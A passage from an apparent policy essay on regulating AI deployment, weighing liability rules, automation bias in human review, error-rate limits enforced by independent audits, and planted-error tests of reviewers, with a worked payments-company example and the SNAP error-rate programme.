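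A second objection is that stricter rules can keep people from using AI where it outperforms humans. Suppose clerks get 3% of payments wrong and an AI system gets 1% wrong, so that errors cost an average of $12 per payment with clerks and $4 with AI. If the company must pay the full $4 under strict liability for AI, but nothing for the mistakes of a reasonably careful clerk, it may keep the clerks even though they do three times the harm. The solution is to apply the same liability rule to both. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would similarly have ruled out the Swedish arrangement, which found more cancers with fewer readings.

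An even-handed rule can still deter worthwhile deployments if deployers pay for all the harm they cause but capture only part of the benefit. A hospital, for example, can't charge for every life that faster screening saves. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would hold back the use of AI agents if firms had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. These are good reasons to count benefits when setting a rule, but weaker reasons to let a firm ignore its errors, because Catalini and colleagues show that unverified systems can be profitable for a firm even when they do harm overall.

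The best-supported objection is that mandating human oversight may produce only nominal oversight. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. These clinicians were trained and doing their own job, so they were presumably the kind of overseers Article 26 calls for.

### Requiring reviewers or requiring results

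A regulator could require a company to employ reviewers, or require it to keep its error rate below a limit and let it decide how. Suppose the payments company will spend no more than $0.6 million on reviewing a million payments. If the law requires a person to approve every payment, the company can afford only the 36-second review. If the law limits errors instead, the company can spend the same money carefully reviewing the riskiest fifth.

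| | Cost of review | Errors left | Cost of those errors to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-second review of every payment | $0.6m | 24,000 | $9.6m |
| Three-minute review of the riskiest fifth | $0.6m | about 16,700 | $6.7m |

The second arrangement leaves about 7,300 fewer errors, but a rule requiring review of every payment would prohibit it. Under a limit on errors, improving the system itself or checking account numbers automatically would also count towards compliance.

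The limit needs a penalty that reflects the harm. A regulator could audit a random sample, estimate the number of errors in the whole million, and charge the company $400 for each. The company would then bear the full loss even if no customer noticed an error or sued. This is the same as the internal error charge from the previous section, except that the company's board can't lower it.

The US food-aid programme SNAP has worked roughly this way for decades. States check random samples of their own cases for overpayments and underpayments, federal staff recheck some of them, and states with persistently high error rates can owe the federal government money. But in 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had used a consultant's methods to make their error rates look lower. To guard against this, a regulator should draw the sample and judge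 the cases itself, or pay somebody independent to do it.

Judging deployers by measured results works best for errors that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to recognise. An audit can find a misread invoice, but deciding whether an insurer should have paid for a nursing-home stay requires a doctor's judgement, and two doctors may disagree. For a very rare disaster, there may be no errors to count until it happens, so it makes more sense to require safeguards such as spending limits, tested procedures for shutting the system down, and people with the authority to do so.

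People may also want a human decision for reasons that an error rate doesn't measure. Someone accused of fraud may want to explain themselves to a person, and a low error rate is little comfort to someone whose case was decided wrongly. A duty to provide an appeal to a person can meet that need without requiring someone to approve every decision first.

Where the law requires human reviewers, it can also require evidence that they catch errors. A court could accept human review as due care only if the deployer produced results from a recent test with planted errors, run under normal working conditions. The payments company could then no longer defend itself by pointing to a 36-second review. Such tests are cheap enough that a small firm might also be able to afford one, perhaps using test cases shared across its industry.
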